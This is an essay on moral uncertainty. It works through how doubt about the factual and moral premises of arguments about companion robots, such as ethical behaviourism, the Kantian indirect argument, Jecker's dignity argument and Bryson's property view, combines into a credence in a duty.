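# How confidence in a moral argument bears on the strength of the duty it supports

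## What does it mean to doubt a moral argument, and for a duty to be strong?

People give arguments for duties such as keeping promises, helping strangers and leaving animals unharmed. Few of these arguments convince everyone, and a person who considers one often ends up fairly sure of it, half sure, or doubtful but not ready to dismiss it. What she ought to do then is a question in moral philosophy that overlaps with epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. Theologians argued over a version of it in the seventeenth century, and philosophers returned to it late in the twentieth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the literature grew considerably after Ted Lockhart published a book on the subject in 2000.

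A woman owns a companion robot built to behave like a pet dog. It follows her around the flat and whimpers when she shoves it. A friend has given her an argument that she ought not to mistreat it. She half suspects the argument contains a mistake but can't find one, and she would admit that it may be sound. What is she now obliged to do?

She might give any of four answers. The first is that her duty shrinks in proportion to her doubt, so that half the confidence leaves her with half the duty. The second is that the duty binds her only if her confidence passes a certain level. The third is that her doubt makes no difference, because whether the argument works doesn't depend on her state of mind. The fourth is that it depends on what she is unsure about, so that doubt about how the robot works might count differently from doubt about morality. It is hard to choose among these without first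 clarifying "doubt" and "strength", since people use both words for several different things.

### Doubting an argument

A person's *credence* in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). If her credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7, her credence that it won't should be 0.3.

Suppose the friend argued that it is wrong to mistreat anything that can suffer, that the robot can suffer, and that it is therefore wrong to mistreat the robot. This argument is *valid*, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true too. A valid argument can still have false premises, and a *sound* argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. Here, "the argument succeeds" means that it is sound. An argument is either sound or not, so "this argument is probably sound" describes the speaker's confidence, just as "the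 train has probably left" does.

The most obvious thing for the owner to doubt is a premise, such as the claim that the robot can suffer. But she could also accept every premise and doubt that the conclusion follows. The friend could have argued instead that dogs whimper when kicked, the robot whimpers when kicked, and it is wrong to kick dogs, so it is wrong to kick the robot. Those premises are all true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further claim about what the whimper shows. The gap is easy to find here, but in an argument of twenty steps, a careful reader can check each one and still reasonably have some credence that she missed something.

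She might also be unsure what kind of duty the conclusion states, even if the argument is sound. "It is wrong to mistreat the robot" could state a *pro tanto* duty, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. Or it could state an *overriding* duty, which outweighs whatever stands against it and so settles what to do. The classic theory of pro tanto duties comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who called them "prima facie" duties. *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (Hurka 2019) explains that on this theory each duty picks out a feature that tends to make acts right or wrong, and the verdict on an act depends on the comparative strengths of the duties on either side. Even very heavy considerations can be pro tanto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of killing one innocent person, which is presumably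 wrong as a way of saving two people but presumably permissible as a way of saving a billion.

Suppose the robot has stopped on a dark staircase, the owner's elderly father is on his way down, and only a hard kick will get it out of his way in time. If the duty not to mistreat the robot is pro tanto, the owner ought to kick it, and she can believe this while being certain that the friend's argument is sound. This doubt differs from the other two because it concerns what the argument establishes, not the argument itself.

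### What makes a duty strong

The strength of a duty is easiest to see when duties conflict. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you pass a burning building with a child inside. You could save the child with no sacrifice except breaking the promise. You must save the child. The *Weighing Reasons* entry illustrates this with weights of 100 units for the rescue and 25 for the promise, and adds that it is controversial whether such weights have precise values. Hurka thinks they have at least rough values, since the duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. He also points out that a view like Ross's requires amounts and not just a ranking, because an act may have only some probability of fulfilling a duty, and that probability has to be multiplied by an amount. The owner's first answer, "half a duty", also makes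 sense only if duties come in amounts.

Some facts affect what one ought to do without having any weight themselves. If you got a promise from me by threatening me, the thre threat may give me no reason to do anything, but it can stop the promise from counting as a reason to do what I promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls such a fact a disabler, and distinguishes it from an attenuator, which reduces a reason's weight. In the robot case, the owner's doubt is an attenuator on the first answer, too much doubt is a disabler on the second, and doubt is neither on the third.

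A duty's strength can be measured by how much a person must sacrifice to fulfil it, as well as by what it outweighs. In a famous example of Peter Singer's, a child is drowning in a pond and you can pull her out, but your clothes will get muddy. Nearly everyone agrees that you must save her. Far fewer would agree if you had to lose both your legs to do it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes. Duties that only forbid things can also require sacrifices. A duty not to lie requires you to pass up money you could make only by lying, and a duty not to kill innocent people requires you to die if killing one is the only way to save your own life. Some philosophers find this last demand too much to ask.

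The two measures don't always go together, though one would expect duties that outweigh more to require more sacrifice as well. Archer (2016) gives an example in *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem*. Charlie, a student nurse, is leaving for his final exam when he finds Jane lying injured on the pavement. She is in no great danger but would recover sooner if he drove her to hospital himself. He would then miss the exam and have to wait two months to resit it. It seems that he may call an ambulance, wait with her until it comes and go to his exam, though driving her would be better. Now suppose that his car won't start and he has access to his neighbour's car, but not her permission to use it. He may take it to drive Jane to hospital, but if Jane were not there, he would not be permitted to take it to get to the exam.

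So Jane's need outweighs the neighbour's claim to her car, yet only the neighbour's claim can require Charlie to miss his exam. Missing it would set him back two months in either case.

Frances Kamm raised the problem in 1985 with a case like the café one, and concluded that there are two scales. One measures what an act may take precedence over, and the other measures how much effort morality can require for it. She was still examining how precedence over a duty relates to the personal sacrifices involved in fulfilling it in *Supererogation and Duty* (Kamm and Heyd, 2023). "Supererogation" is doing good beyond what duty requires.

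Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, argues that Kamm's two scales give the wrong result once the rescuer has more options. Suppose you can keep a lunch promise, do nothing, or save one person from a collapsing building by letting it crush both your arms. If you could also save two people with the same injury, it would be wrong to save only one, since saving the second requires no further sacrifice. You may still decline the sacrifice and go to lunch. But on Kamm's view, as Muñoz reads it, saving one person has even more justification than keeping the promise, so anything that ruled out saving only one would also rule out lunch. Since lunch is still permissible, the view implies that it is also permissible to save one person and pointlessly leave the other to die.

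Muñoz's own explanation is that people are permitted to protect themselves, and that the weight of this permission depends on which two options they are comparing. You may do nothing rather than rescue, because you would lose your arms in the rescue, but you may not do nothing rather than keep your promise, because your arms are safe either way. This can't fully explain Charlie's case, since he does lose something by leaving the neighbour's car where it is. For a case like his, Muñoz borrows the idea that people are no longer permitted to pursue their own interests when doing so would violate somebody's rights. That seems right for the exam. I would find Muñoz's account the more convincing of the two if it didn't rely on a fairly strong claim about rights. Either way, we can't infer how much a duty requires someone to sacrifice from what the duty outweighs. The owner could decide that her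 doubt reduces the money and trouble she must spend on the robot without settling whether it also makes the duty give way sooner to her other duties.

The third measure is how grave it is to breach the duty. Murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car, which is more seriously wrong than missing a lunch you promised to attend. Hurka suggests checking such judgements against the responses a wrong calls for, such as how much guilt the person should feel and how much blame or punishment she deserves. The check is rough because blame also depends on motive, which on many views has no bearing on how wrong the act itself was. For example, someone who kills out of sadistic hatred deserves more blame than someone who kills in anger at an injustice.

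When an act breaks a duty and does nothing else of moral importance, its gravity depends on the strength of the duty. But a wrong act may also fulfil another duty. Hurka compares an act that violates a duty of strength ten while fulfilling one of strength six with an act that violates a duty of strength six while fulfilling one of strength one. If only the broken duty matters, the first act is worse. If the gap between the two duties matters, the second is worse, by five to four. He finds the gap view more plausible for duties to do good. Someone who ought to save ten people from drowning, but saves only six because he wants to catch the start of a television show, has done wrong, but surely not as gravely as if he had saved nobody. For other duties Hurka leans, with some hesitation, towards counting only the broken duty. On that view, stealing money is about as wrong when the thief uses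 it to pay a debt as when he doesn't. The duty to save the ten is equally strong whether the man saves six or none, so its strength alone doesn't determine how bad it is to break it.

### What one ought to do, given what one knows

"Ought" is also ambiguous, as a medical example from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the example in its entry on uncertainty. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which.

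Her *objective* duty, what she ought to do given all the facts, known or not, is to prescribe the perfect cure, whichever drug that is. Her *evidence-relative* duty, what she ought to do given the evidence she has, is obviously to prescribe A. The entry illustrates the reasoning with invented values: 100 for a perfect cure, 90 for a partial one and −100 for the patient's death. With even odds, B and C each average 0, while A is worth 90. Yet A is the only drug she can be sure is objectively wrong. So what one ought to do on the evidence is not always what is most likely to be objectively right, because it also matters how bad the mistakes would be.

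A person's credence can also differ from what her evidence supports. If the owner's credence in the friend's argument is 0.9 only because she watched a sad film about a robot last night, her evidence may support a much lower one. Some philosophers ask what a person ought to do given her credences, and others ask what she ought to do given her evidence. The two questions have the same answer if her credences match her evidence.

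Factual uncertainty is doubt about how things are or what will happen, while *moral uncertainty* is doubt about what morality requires, which can remain even when all the relevant facts are known. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) illustrates the difference with two cases. Barbara, a police officer who has promised to practise her shooting, is 90 per cent sure that the range is empty but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, but he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he gives that view a 10 per cent chance of being correct. Barbara is unsure whether anyone is there, whereas Bob knows what he would be doing and that women drive as well as men, so his doubt is only about morality. Barbara plainly shouldn't shoot. Philosophers disagree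 about whether Bob should give his doubt any weight, and Harman thinks he shouldn't.

Doubt about a robot's moral status (whether it matters for its own sake and one can wrong it) is harder to classify, because it usually has two parts. Danaher (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, classes it as moral uncertainty but allows that the line between moral and factual doubt can blur. Whether the robot feels anything is a question of fact, though a very hard one. Whether feeling is what gives a thing moral status is a moral question, and Danaher mentions people who think that parts of the natural environment have moral standing without having minds.

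It is better to keep the parts separate. Faced with the friend's argument, the owner might be certain that it is wrong to mistreat anything that can suffer, but give only a 0.2 chance that the robot can. Her neighbour might be certain that the robot suffers, but give only a 0.2 chance to the principle that suffering in a machine matters as it does in an animal. Both would have a credence of 0.2 that the argument is sound, but the owner's doubt would be like Barbara's and the neighbour's like Bob's.

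## What are the arguments about companion robots, and how well supported are they?

The argument that the friend gave the robot dog's owner is a short version of one that philosophers have worked out in detail. Some philosophers offer another reason for treating a robot well. They would tell the owner to stop shoving the robot even if it feels nothing, because the habit may worsen her behaviour towards people. Another argument is that societies should help lonely old people to get robot companions. By contrast, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be property and that nobody owes them anything.

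Each of these arguments has both factual and moral premises. Some of the arguments are better supported than others, and the weakest premise is factual in some and at least partly moral in others.

### A robot that behaves like a dog

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues from two premises:

1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people widely agree has moral status, we ought to treat the robot as having the same status. (Moral, but with a claim about evidence inside it.)
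2. Robots can behave in roughly the same way as such beings. (Factual.)

It follows that it can be right to treat a robot as having moral status. Danaher calls the view behind the first premise *ethical behaviourism*. He accepts that animals have moral status because they are *sentient*, meaning that they can feel pleasure and pain, and his claim is about how we find this out. Nobody can observe a dog's pain directly. We see the dog yelp and keep away from whatever hurt it, and we infer that it was in pain. If this behaviour is good enough evidence in a dog, it should be good enough in a robot, and anyone who rejects it in the robot has to reconsider relying on it in the dog. He thinks brain scans don't remove the need to rely on behaviour, because neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in the scanner what they are feeling.

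The behaviour has to be consistent. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him jumping a hundred times. You would conclude from this further behaviour, without looking inside him, that he had been faking. Danaher thinks we should test robots in the same way. If the owner's robot whimpered when she shoved it but then walked straight back into her foot every time, that would count against its being in pain.

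He also argues that it doesn't matter what a robot is made of. Suppose you find out that your spouse of twenty years, who still acts as lovingly as ever, is an alien with a silicon-based biology. It would be cruel to decide that your spouse no longer matters morally.

One can agree about the spouse and still reject the first premise. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, points out that when we infer pain from a yelp, we are looking for the best explanation of the yelp. With a real dog, the best explanation is that the dog is in pain. A robot dog might yelp because it is in pain or because its designers built it to yelp when hit. We know that its designers did build it to yelp, and we have no idea how anyone could build a robot that feels pain. Even if a manufacturer knew how, adding pain would complicate the product without improving its behaviour. So the second explanation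 is far more plausible.

Smids argues that a robot's physical make-up is also evidence. A dog's nerves and brain resemble ours because dogs and humans share ancestors, and we know that ours produce pain. A robot has no such nerves or brain. Smids borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff Sebo, in which we are unsure whether a lobster is sentient but less confident that a functionally identical robot lobster is. Smids allows that silicon might support consciousness, but we don't yet know that it can, as we do with brains. The alien spouse is not a counterexample, since nobody built the spouse to imitate a loving person.

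Danaher had considered an earlier version of the point about design, and replied that being designed can't rule out moral status. Parents may one day choose their babies' genes, and those babies will matter as much as any others. That is true, but Smids can accept this and still say that pain behaviour is weaker evidence of pain in something designed to show that behaviour.

The case would be harder if the owner's robot had learned to whimper by itself, because people shove it less when it does. No designer's intention would then explain the whimper. We could still explain it without mentioning pain, by saying that the robot whimpers because whimpering works. But whimpering presumably worked for the ancestors of dogs too, and we don't conclude that dogs feel nothing. The argument against the robot's pain would then have to rest mostly on its physical make-up, and it would be weaker than the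 argument about a robot programmed to yelp.

Smids also objects that Danaher states his conclusions without qualification, as if we could be as confident about the robot as about the animal. If ethical behaviourism rests on an analogy between the two, it can give its conclusion only moderate support, as analogies generally do. The objection isn't entirely fair, because Danaher says at one point that we "probably" owe the robot the same duties, though elsewhere he says that we must give it the same status. The owner could also be almost certain that dogs feel pain and still treat her robot's whimper as some, but much weaker, evidence of pain.

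The doubt may also be about morality as well as evidence. Smids imagines a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it and wags its tail like a dog. No real animal behaves like this, so there is nothing to compare the robot with. But if a robot dog has moral status, surely this robot does too, because whatever gives the robot dog its status could be present in it too. So we have to decide which property gives a being moral status and then ask whether that property explains what the robot does, rather than just look for similar behaviour. Danaher wanted to stay neutral about this, because philosophers disagree about whether the property is sentience, sophisticated thought or something else. If Smids is right, anyone who uses the argument takes on that moral disagreement as well as the factual doubt about what goes on inside robots.

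The second premise is easier to accept because it is about what robots can do, not what they do now. How soon they will do it depends on whose behaviour they have to match. A robot would have to be very sophisticated to behave like a competent adult human, but Danaher suggests that robots may already be close to matching animals with simple behaviour, such as chickens or mice. He adds that even the best robots might fail this lower test, and that only detailed investigation could settle the question. A robot that follows its owner around and whimpers when she shoves it does two of the things that dogs do, but it is still far from behaving like a dog.

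### What mistreating a robot may do to people

Kant believed that we have no duties to animals, because they aren't rational. But he also thought that a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does something wrong, because people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. Kate Darling, who studies how people interact with robots, has extended this thought to robotic companions. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the resulting argument like this:

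1. If we regularly treat lifelike robots badly, we become more likely to treat people badly. (Factual.)
2. We ought to avoid doing things that would make us more likely to treat people badly. (Moral.)
3. So we ought to avoid treating lifelike robots badly.

"Badly" here means in ways that would be wrong if the robots had moral status. The duty in the conclusion is an *indirect duty*, which is about robots but which we owe to people. Some critics object that this treats the robot as a mere instrument for improving human behaviour. Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots aren't sentient, so there is nobody to treat as an instrument. Because of this assumption, people who reject ethical behaviourism can still use the argument. The owner could be certain that her robot feels nothing and still have this reason to stop shoving it.

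The first premise consists of three linked claims: lifelike robots trigger the same moral reactions as people and animals do, those reactions weaken if we keep suppressing them, and we then treat people worse.

There is a fair amount of evidence for the claim about reactions. The best-known examples are Darling's workshops with robot baby dinosaurs called Pleos. As Flattery describes them, groups of participants spent about 45 minutes with their Pleos before Darling told them to punish the robots, and everyone resisted to some degree. When she told them to destroy the robots, they all refused, though they believed that the Pleos felt nothing. The workshops weren't controlled experiments, but some of the formal studies point the same way. In two studies from 2007, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues found that people were more reluctant to hit a robot or switch it off if it simulated intelligence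 and emotion. In a 2009 study by Riek and colleagues, people who watched videos of robots being treated harshly felt more empathy when the robots looked human. Darling and her colleagues found in 2015 that people empathised more with small robot bugs when the experimenters described the bugs as having mental lives.

The public reacts similarly. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, to show how well it keeps its balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, though nobody seems to have thought that Spot was suffering.

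This evidence helps answer an objection from the philosopher Paula Sweeney. She argues that cruelty to robots is unlike cruelty to animals, because we believe that animals feel pain and that robots don't. Getting used to smashing things we believe are unfeeling may therefore not get us used to hurting things we believe can feel. Flattery replies that our moral reactions seem to depend mainly on how a thing behaves, and much less on what we believe about it. The Pleo workshops suggest that believing the robot feels nothing isn't enough to stop these reactions.

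These studies provide much less evidence for the rest of the chain. Participants refused to hurt robots, hesitated, or disliked watching. Testing the premise would require studying people who regularly mistreat robots to see whether they then treat other people worse. Flattery reports no known study that shows such a causal link, and says that Darling has acknowledged the same gap. We can't infer the link from the strength of the initial reaction alone. Nurses have to get over their reluctance to stick needles into people, and this doesn't seem to make them any readier to hurt anyone off duty. Perhaps people who kick robots likewise lose only their reluctance to kick robots.

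Direct evidence is lacking, so both sides turn to analogies. Sceptics compare robots with violent video games, because decades of argument haven't established that the games lead to real violence. Flattery makes two points in reply. First, it isn't surprising that researchers haven't found a link to violence, because the decisive experiment would unethically give long-term players the equipment and opportunity to assault someone. Second, there is some evidence of milder effects. The American Psychological Association stated in a 2020 resolution, which drew on a review of many studies, that violent games are associated with more aggressive behaviour and less empathy. Other researchers have found no such link.

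Flattery argues that cruelty to animals is a better comparison, since robots and animals both have bodies and move around in the same room as us. There is significant evidence that people who are violent to animals are also more often violent to people. But this doesn't show whether either causes the other. A lack of empathy might lead someone both to kick dogs and to hit people. Flattery grants this, but argues that abusing animals could still entrench the lack of empathy, and that it would be surprising if habitual cruelty never contributed to violence against people.

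Neither analogy is close enough to settle the matter. Video game players know that their victims feel nothing, as the robot's owner does, but their victims are on a screen. People who abuse animals have a body in front of them, as the owner does, but they presumably know that the animal can feel. It isn't obvious which similarity matters more. It is reasonable to think that the first premise may be true, but hard to see how anyone could be confident of it.

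The second premise seems more plausible, but only if its duty is pro tanto. A few drinks make people more likely to treat others badly, and a stressful job such as policing may too, but hardly anyone thinks we must always avoid these things. When Flattery asks whether the argument justifies laws, he accepts that it can't justify banning everything that carries such a risk. Presumably the duty to avoid an activity depends on how much the activity raises the risk of bad treatment, how bad that treatment would be, and what we would give up by avoiding it.

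Susan Anderson, a philosopher, defends a version of the argument with a much stronger moral premise. She holds that we must require respectful treatment of things without moral standing if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. This makes the factual premise very easy to accept, since there is surely some chance of that. But it makes the moral premise hard to believe, because almost anything has some chance of making people treat each other worse. Anderson's version therefore moves the doubt about the argument from psychology to morality.

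The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the premises, because the first premise is about treating robots badly *regularly* and so doesn't count against kicking one once. The owner who kicks her robot off a dark staircase to save her father from falling isn't forming a habit.

### Robot companions for lonely old people

Jecker (2021), in *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, describes Li Wei, an 81-year-old widower who lives alone in a Hong Kong high-rise. His daughter is his main visitor, but she comes less often since the birth of her second child, who needs intensive support. Most of his old friends rarely go out or have moved into care homes, and he finds it hard to make new ones. Jecker thinks that someone like Li Wei should have access to a "friendbot", a robot that would help him wash and dress but would also chat, play cards and coax him out for a walk. Her argument covers robots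 for physical care and for sex as well. Applied to companions, it runs:

1. Respecting people's dignity requires reasonable efforts to keep their central human capabilities above a minimum level. (Moral.)
2. In the future, robot companions could be an integral part of such efforts. (Factual, at first sight.)
3. Some isolated older people have no other way of keeping these capabilities above the minimum. (Factual.)
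4. So in the future, respecting their dignity may require reasonable efforts to give them access to robot companions.

Capabilities are the things a person is able to do and be. The idea comes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who used it in their theories of justice. Jecker lists ten central capabilities and thinks five of Li Wei's are at risk: living out a life story that means something to him, being healthy, feeling and expressing emotions, having relationships, and playing.

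Jecker concludes that dignity *may* require these efforts, so a reader can be very confident that her argument is sound and still not know whether anybody has a duty to provide a robot now. If she had concluded that Hong Kong must offer Li Wei a robot next year, her conclusion would have supported a more definite duty but been easier to doubt.

To support the claim that some people have no alternative, she cites figures on older people living alone. In Japan, the proportion rose from 7 per cent in 1960 to 33 per cent in 2005. But many people who live alone have friends and visitors. A more relevant figure is the proportion of Americans aged 65 and over who live alone with little or no social support, which is about 22 per cent.

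Even these people may lack company only because nobody has paid for any. If the city could send someone to see Li Wei twice a week, it would be odd to say that a robot was his only option. Jecker answers that ageing societies won't have enough workers, and that hiring carers from poorer countries leaves those countries short of carers and often leads to abuses such as unpaid wages. This is a good answer if Li Wei needs someone all day, but it is less convincing if he mostly needs a few hours of conversation.

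The evidence that robots could help comes mainly from robot pets. A 2008 study by Banks and colleagues in long-term care facilities found that a robotic dog reduced loneliness as effectively as a living one. In another facility, robotic seals helped staff build rapport with withdrawn residents. Jecker doesn't report how large the effects were, and neither case involved a robot friend for a man living at home. She expects a friendbot to do more for Li Wei than a pet would, because it would be sociable in human ways, but this is a prediction, since nobody has built one. She also cites a 2020 report from the US National Academies on the harm associated with isolation and loneliness, including a 50 per cent higher rate of dementia and a 32 per cent higher rate of stroke. These figures are a strong reason to do something about loneliness, but they don't show that a robot's company would prevent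 dementia or strokes.

Many critics would object even if the robots worked. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describes two forms of the objection from deception. Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that a relationship with a robot rests on deception, because the robot can't really reciprocate and is made to seem as if it does only to win acceptance. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argue that a relationship is meaningful only if both sides can feel affection and concern for each other.

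Li Wei might not be deceived, in the sense of believing something false. Smids cites research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues in which most people, when asked directly, knew that Aibo, a robot dog, and Paro, a robot seal, didn't have the emotions they seemed to have. This is less reassuring about people with dementia, and it doesn't answer the Sparrows, who could say that the relationship is empty whether or not Li Wei knows it.

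Jecker replies that we value many relationships that lack full reciprocity, such as a child's bond with a pet rat or a nurse's care for an unconscious patient. She thinks it matters whether a friendbot adds something to Li Wei's life and restores his capabilities to the minimum, but not whether it is really a friend.

This works well for some capabilities. If Li Wei wants to play cards, it hardly matters whether his opponent enjoys the game. Relationships are more difficult. Jecker defines the relevant capability, affiliation, as being able to live for and in relation to *others*, but she says a friendbot would support it by letting Li Wei live in relation to *something* outside himself. If a robot isn't an "other", Li Wei may feel less lonely without coming any closer to affiliation. So the second premise, which looked purely factual, depends partly on what makes a relationship worth having,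 and no trial of robots could settle that.

The Sparrows also have a more practical worry. They imagine a care home where robots wash, feed and entertain the residents, who need never speak to any human except each other, their families and community workers. Nyholm reports the related concern that less human contact could leave old people more stressed and speed up their mental decline. If Li Wei's daughter visits less because she knows he has the robot, the robot will have helped create the isolation that was supposed to justify it. This objection is factual, and researchers could test it by counting visits.

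Another problem is who controls the robot. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange 2026) describes how, after the company behind the AI companion app Replika changed it in February 2023, users found that companions they had talked to for months or years had become cold and distant. Lange thinks it is pro tanto wrong to design a product that encourages people to trust and rely on it as they would a friend when the company can change or withdraw it at will. He is writing about AI companions in general, but a friendbot for old people would have the same weakness if it got its software from the manufacturer. Li Wei's capabilities would stay above the minimum only as long as the company didn't change or withdraw his robot.

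Jecker's argument is also in tension with Danaher's ethical behaviourism. Jecker counts it as an advantage of robot carers that they don't mind being yelled at and that, on most accounts, they don't have moral standing on a par with humans. But a convincing friendbot is the sort of robot Danaher thinks we should treat as having moral status. The more confident someone is that Danaher is right, the more they should worry about making such a robot and giving it to a lonely man as a companion.

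### Robots as property

In October 2017, at a conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face. Bryson called this insulting, Danaher reports, because the Saudi government didn't recognise the full rights of many human beings, particularly women and migrant workers. She had argued in 2010 that robots should be "slaves", by which she meant property without any rights. As Flattery summarises her position, it depends on roughly these claims:

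1. The robots that exist are not conscious. (Factual.)
2. Nobody can wrong a thing that is not conscious. (Moral.)
3. Treating robots like people dehumanises people and takes care and resources away from them. (Factual.)
4. Designers ought to avoid making robots to which their owners would have obligations. (Moral.)
5. So robots should be property, and nobody should owe them anything.

The first claim rests on the same evidence that Smids uses against ethical behaviourism, and that evidence is fairly strong for a robot like the owner's. Bryson accepts that engineers might one day build a robot that suffers. She makes the fourth claim because she thinks they shouldn't, or at least shouldn't build one that people could own.

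Some philosophers reject the second claim. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh think that moral status depends on how we relate to a thing, not on what it is like inside. They suggest that we bring an animal into our moral circle partly by naming it and letting it into our homes. If the same goes for robots, the owner's robot dog may already matter morally, whether or not it is conscious. Danaher doubts that such relationships are necessary. It would be strange to deny moral status to a robot that behaved exactly like a human being because nobody had named it. His example doesn't show that a name and a home are never enough, but it is hard to believe that they are enough. People have treated robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and it doesn't seem to follow that anyone could wrong a vacuum cleaner.

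If Bryson's first two claims are true, the owner can't wrong her robot, but she might still owe other people a duty not to mistreat it. Flattery notes that Bryson doesn't consider the indirect argument, and those two claims don't conflict with it.

The third claim is meant to show that giving robots rights would be harmful, not merely pointless. Smids shares this concern, pointing out that adults and children may spend time and energy on robots that they could have spent on people, and that someone might even risk her life to save a robot that wasn't worth it. This could easily happen, but time with a robot dog might instead replace time watching television, in which case nobody loses anything. Neither Smids nor Flattery cites any measurement of how much attention robots take from people. Supporters of the indirect argument worry that harsh treatment of robots spreads to people, while Bryson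 worries that kind treatment of robots comes at people's expense. Both could be right, but there is little direct evidence for either.

The fourth claim is advice to designers, so it doesn't help an owner whose robot's designers ignored it. If a company sold her a robot that could suffer, paying for it would hardly entitle her to hurt it. Danaher makes this point about ownership in general, noting that the law forbids people from being cruel to animals they own. Bryson could agree, because her advice to designers makes sense only if owners could have obligations to their robots.

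These are the weakest premises of the four arguments, with the evidence for each:

| Argument | Weakest premise | Kind | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical behaviourism | If a robot behaves like a being with moral status, we ought to treat it as having that status | Moral, but much of the doubt is about what counts as evidence of an inner life | We do infer animals' pain from their behaviour. A robot's design and lack of nerves suggest another explanation of the same behaviour. |
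| Indirect argument | Regularly mistreating lifelike robots makes us more likely to mistreat people | Factual | Workshops and experiments show that people are reluctant to hurt robots. Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating them affects how we treat people, and the analogies are inconclusive. |
| Jecker's dignity argument | Robot companions could be an integral part of supporting people's central capabilities | Factual, with a moral question about what makes a relationship worth having | Robot pets have reduced loneliness in care facilities. The robot friends in the argument don't exist yet. |
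| Bryson's property argument | Treating robots like people dehumanises people and takes care and resources from them | Factual | It is plausible that time spent on robots sometimes comes at people's expense, but Flattery and Smids cite no measurements. |

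## How does doubt about an argument pass to its conclusion?

Suppose the owner reads about how her robot works, becomes certain that it can't suffer, and rejects her friend's argument, which assumes that it can. It doesn't follow that she may mistreat it, because the indirect argument doesn't depend on whether the robot can suffer.

An argument can fail even though its conclusion is true. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a case from physics. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this reply. Nobody is around to observe a destroyed planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems.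 They corrected the argument and still concluded that the risk was very low, below one in a trillion per year.

So the owner has to consider two possibilities. If the friend's argument is sound, its conclusion is true and she has the duty. If it is unsound, she may still have the duty on other grounds. Her credence in the duty should therefore be:

**probability of the duty = (probability that the argument is sound) + (probability that it is unsound) × (probability of the duty if it is unsound)**

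Suppose someone thinks an argument for a duty has a 0.5 chance of being sound, and that there is a 0.2 chance she has the duty if it isn't. Her credence in the duty should be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is 0.6.

Ord and his colleagues apply the same reasoning to reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the chance of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. A reader might think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. For that reader, the overall chance of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

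In their example, the argument is almost certainly sound, and the possibility of a flaw matters only because the report's figure is so tiny. The arguments about robots are much more likely to fail, so it matters what the owner should think if they fail, even when the figures involved aren't tiny.

The hardest thing to estimate is the probability that the owner has the duty even if the argument for it fails. Ord and colleagues say the same about catastrophes, where people have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were wrong. For the owner, the probability depends partly on how the argument fails. If it fails because the robot can't suffer, every other argument that relies on its suffering fails too. If it fails only because "it is wrong to mistreat anything that can suffer" is slightly too sweeping, a more careful principle might still cover the robot, and the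 owner should count that among the other grounds for the duty.

### From the premises to the duty

To use the formula, we need the probability that the argument is sound, which depends on its premises. The indirect argument's two premises are that regularly mistreating lifelike robots makes us more likely to mistreat people, and that we ought to avoid things that have this effect. We take the conclusion to be only that we ought not to mistreat such robots *regularly*, so that it follows from the premises.

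Suppose the owner has a credence of 0.4 in the factual premise and 0.95 in the moral premise. If the premises are *independent*, the probability that both are true is 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. Independence means that learning whether one premise is true wouldn't change her credence in the other. That seems reasonable to assume here, since a study of how robot owners behave would hardly show whether it is wrong to risk mistreating people.

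If we don't assume the premises are independent, her probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.4. The upper limit is 0.4 because both can't be true unless the factual premise is. Her 0.05 of doubt about the moral premise can lower that figure by at most 0.05, which gives the lower limit.

If she also thinks the duty has a 0.1 chance of holding when the argument fails, her credence in the duty should be 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.1, or about 0.44.

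Her doubt about the factual premise lowers this figure much more than her doubt about the moral premise does. Flattery assumes that the moral premise is true. If the owner did the same, her credence in the duty would rise only to 0.46, whereas certainty about the factual premise would raise it to about 0.96. She would therefore learn more about whether she has this duty from a good study of people who kick robots than from reading more ethics.

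Making one premise of an argument safer doesn't help much if it makes the other less plausible. In Susan Anderson's "any chance" version, someone might give the factual premise a probability of 0.99, but if they give the moral premise only 0.2, the probability that both are true is about 0.2.

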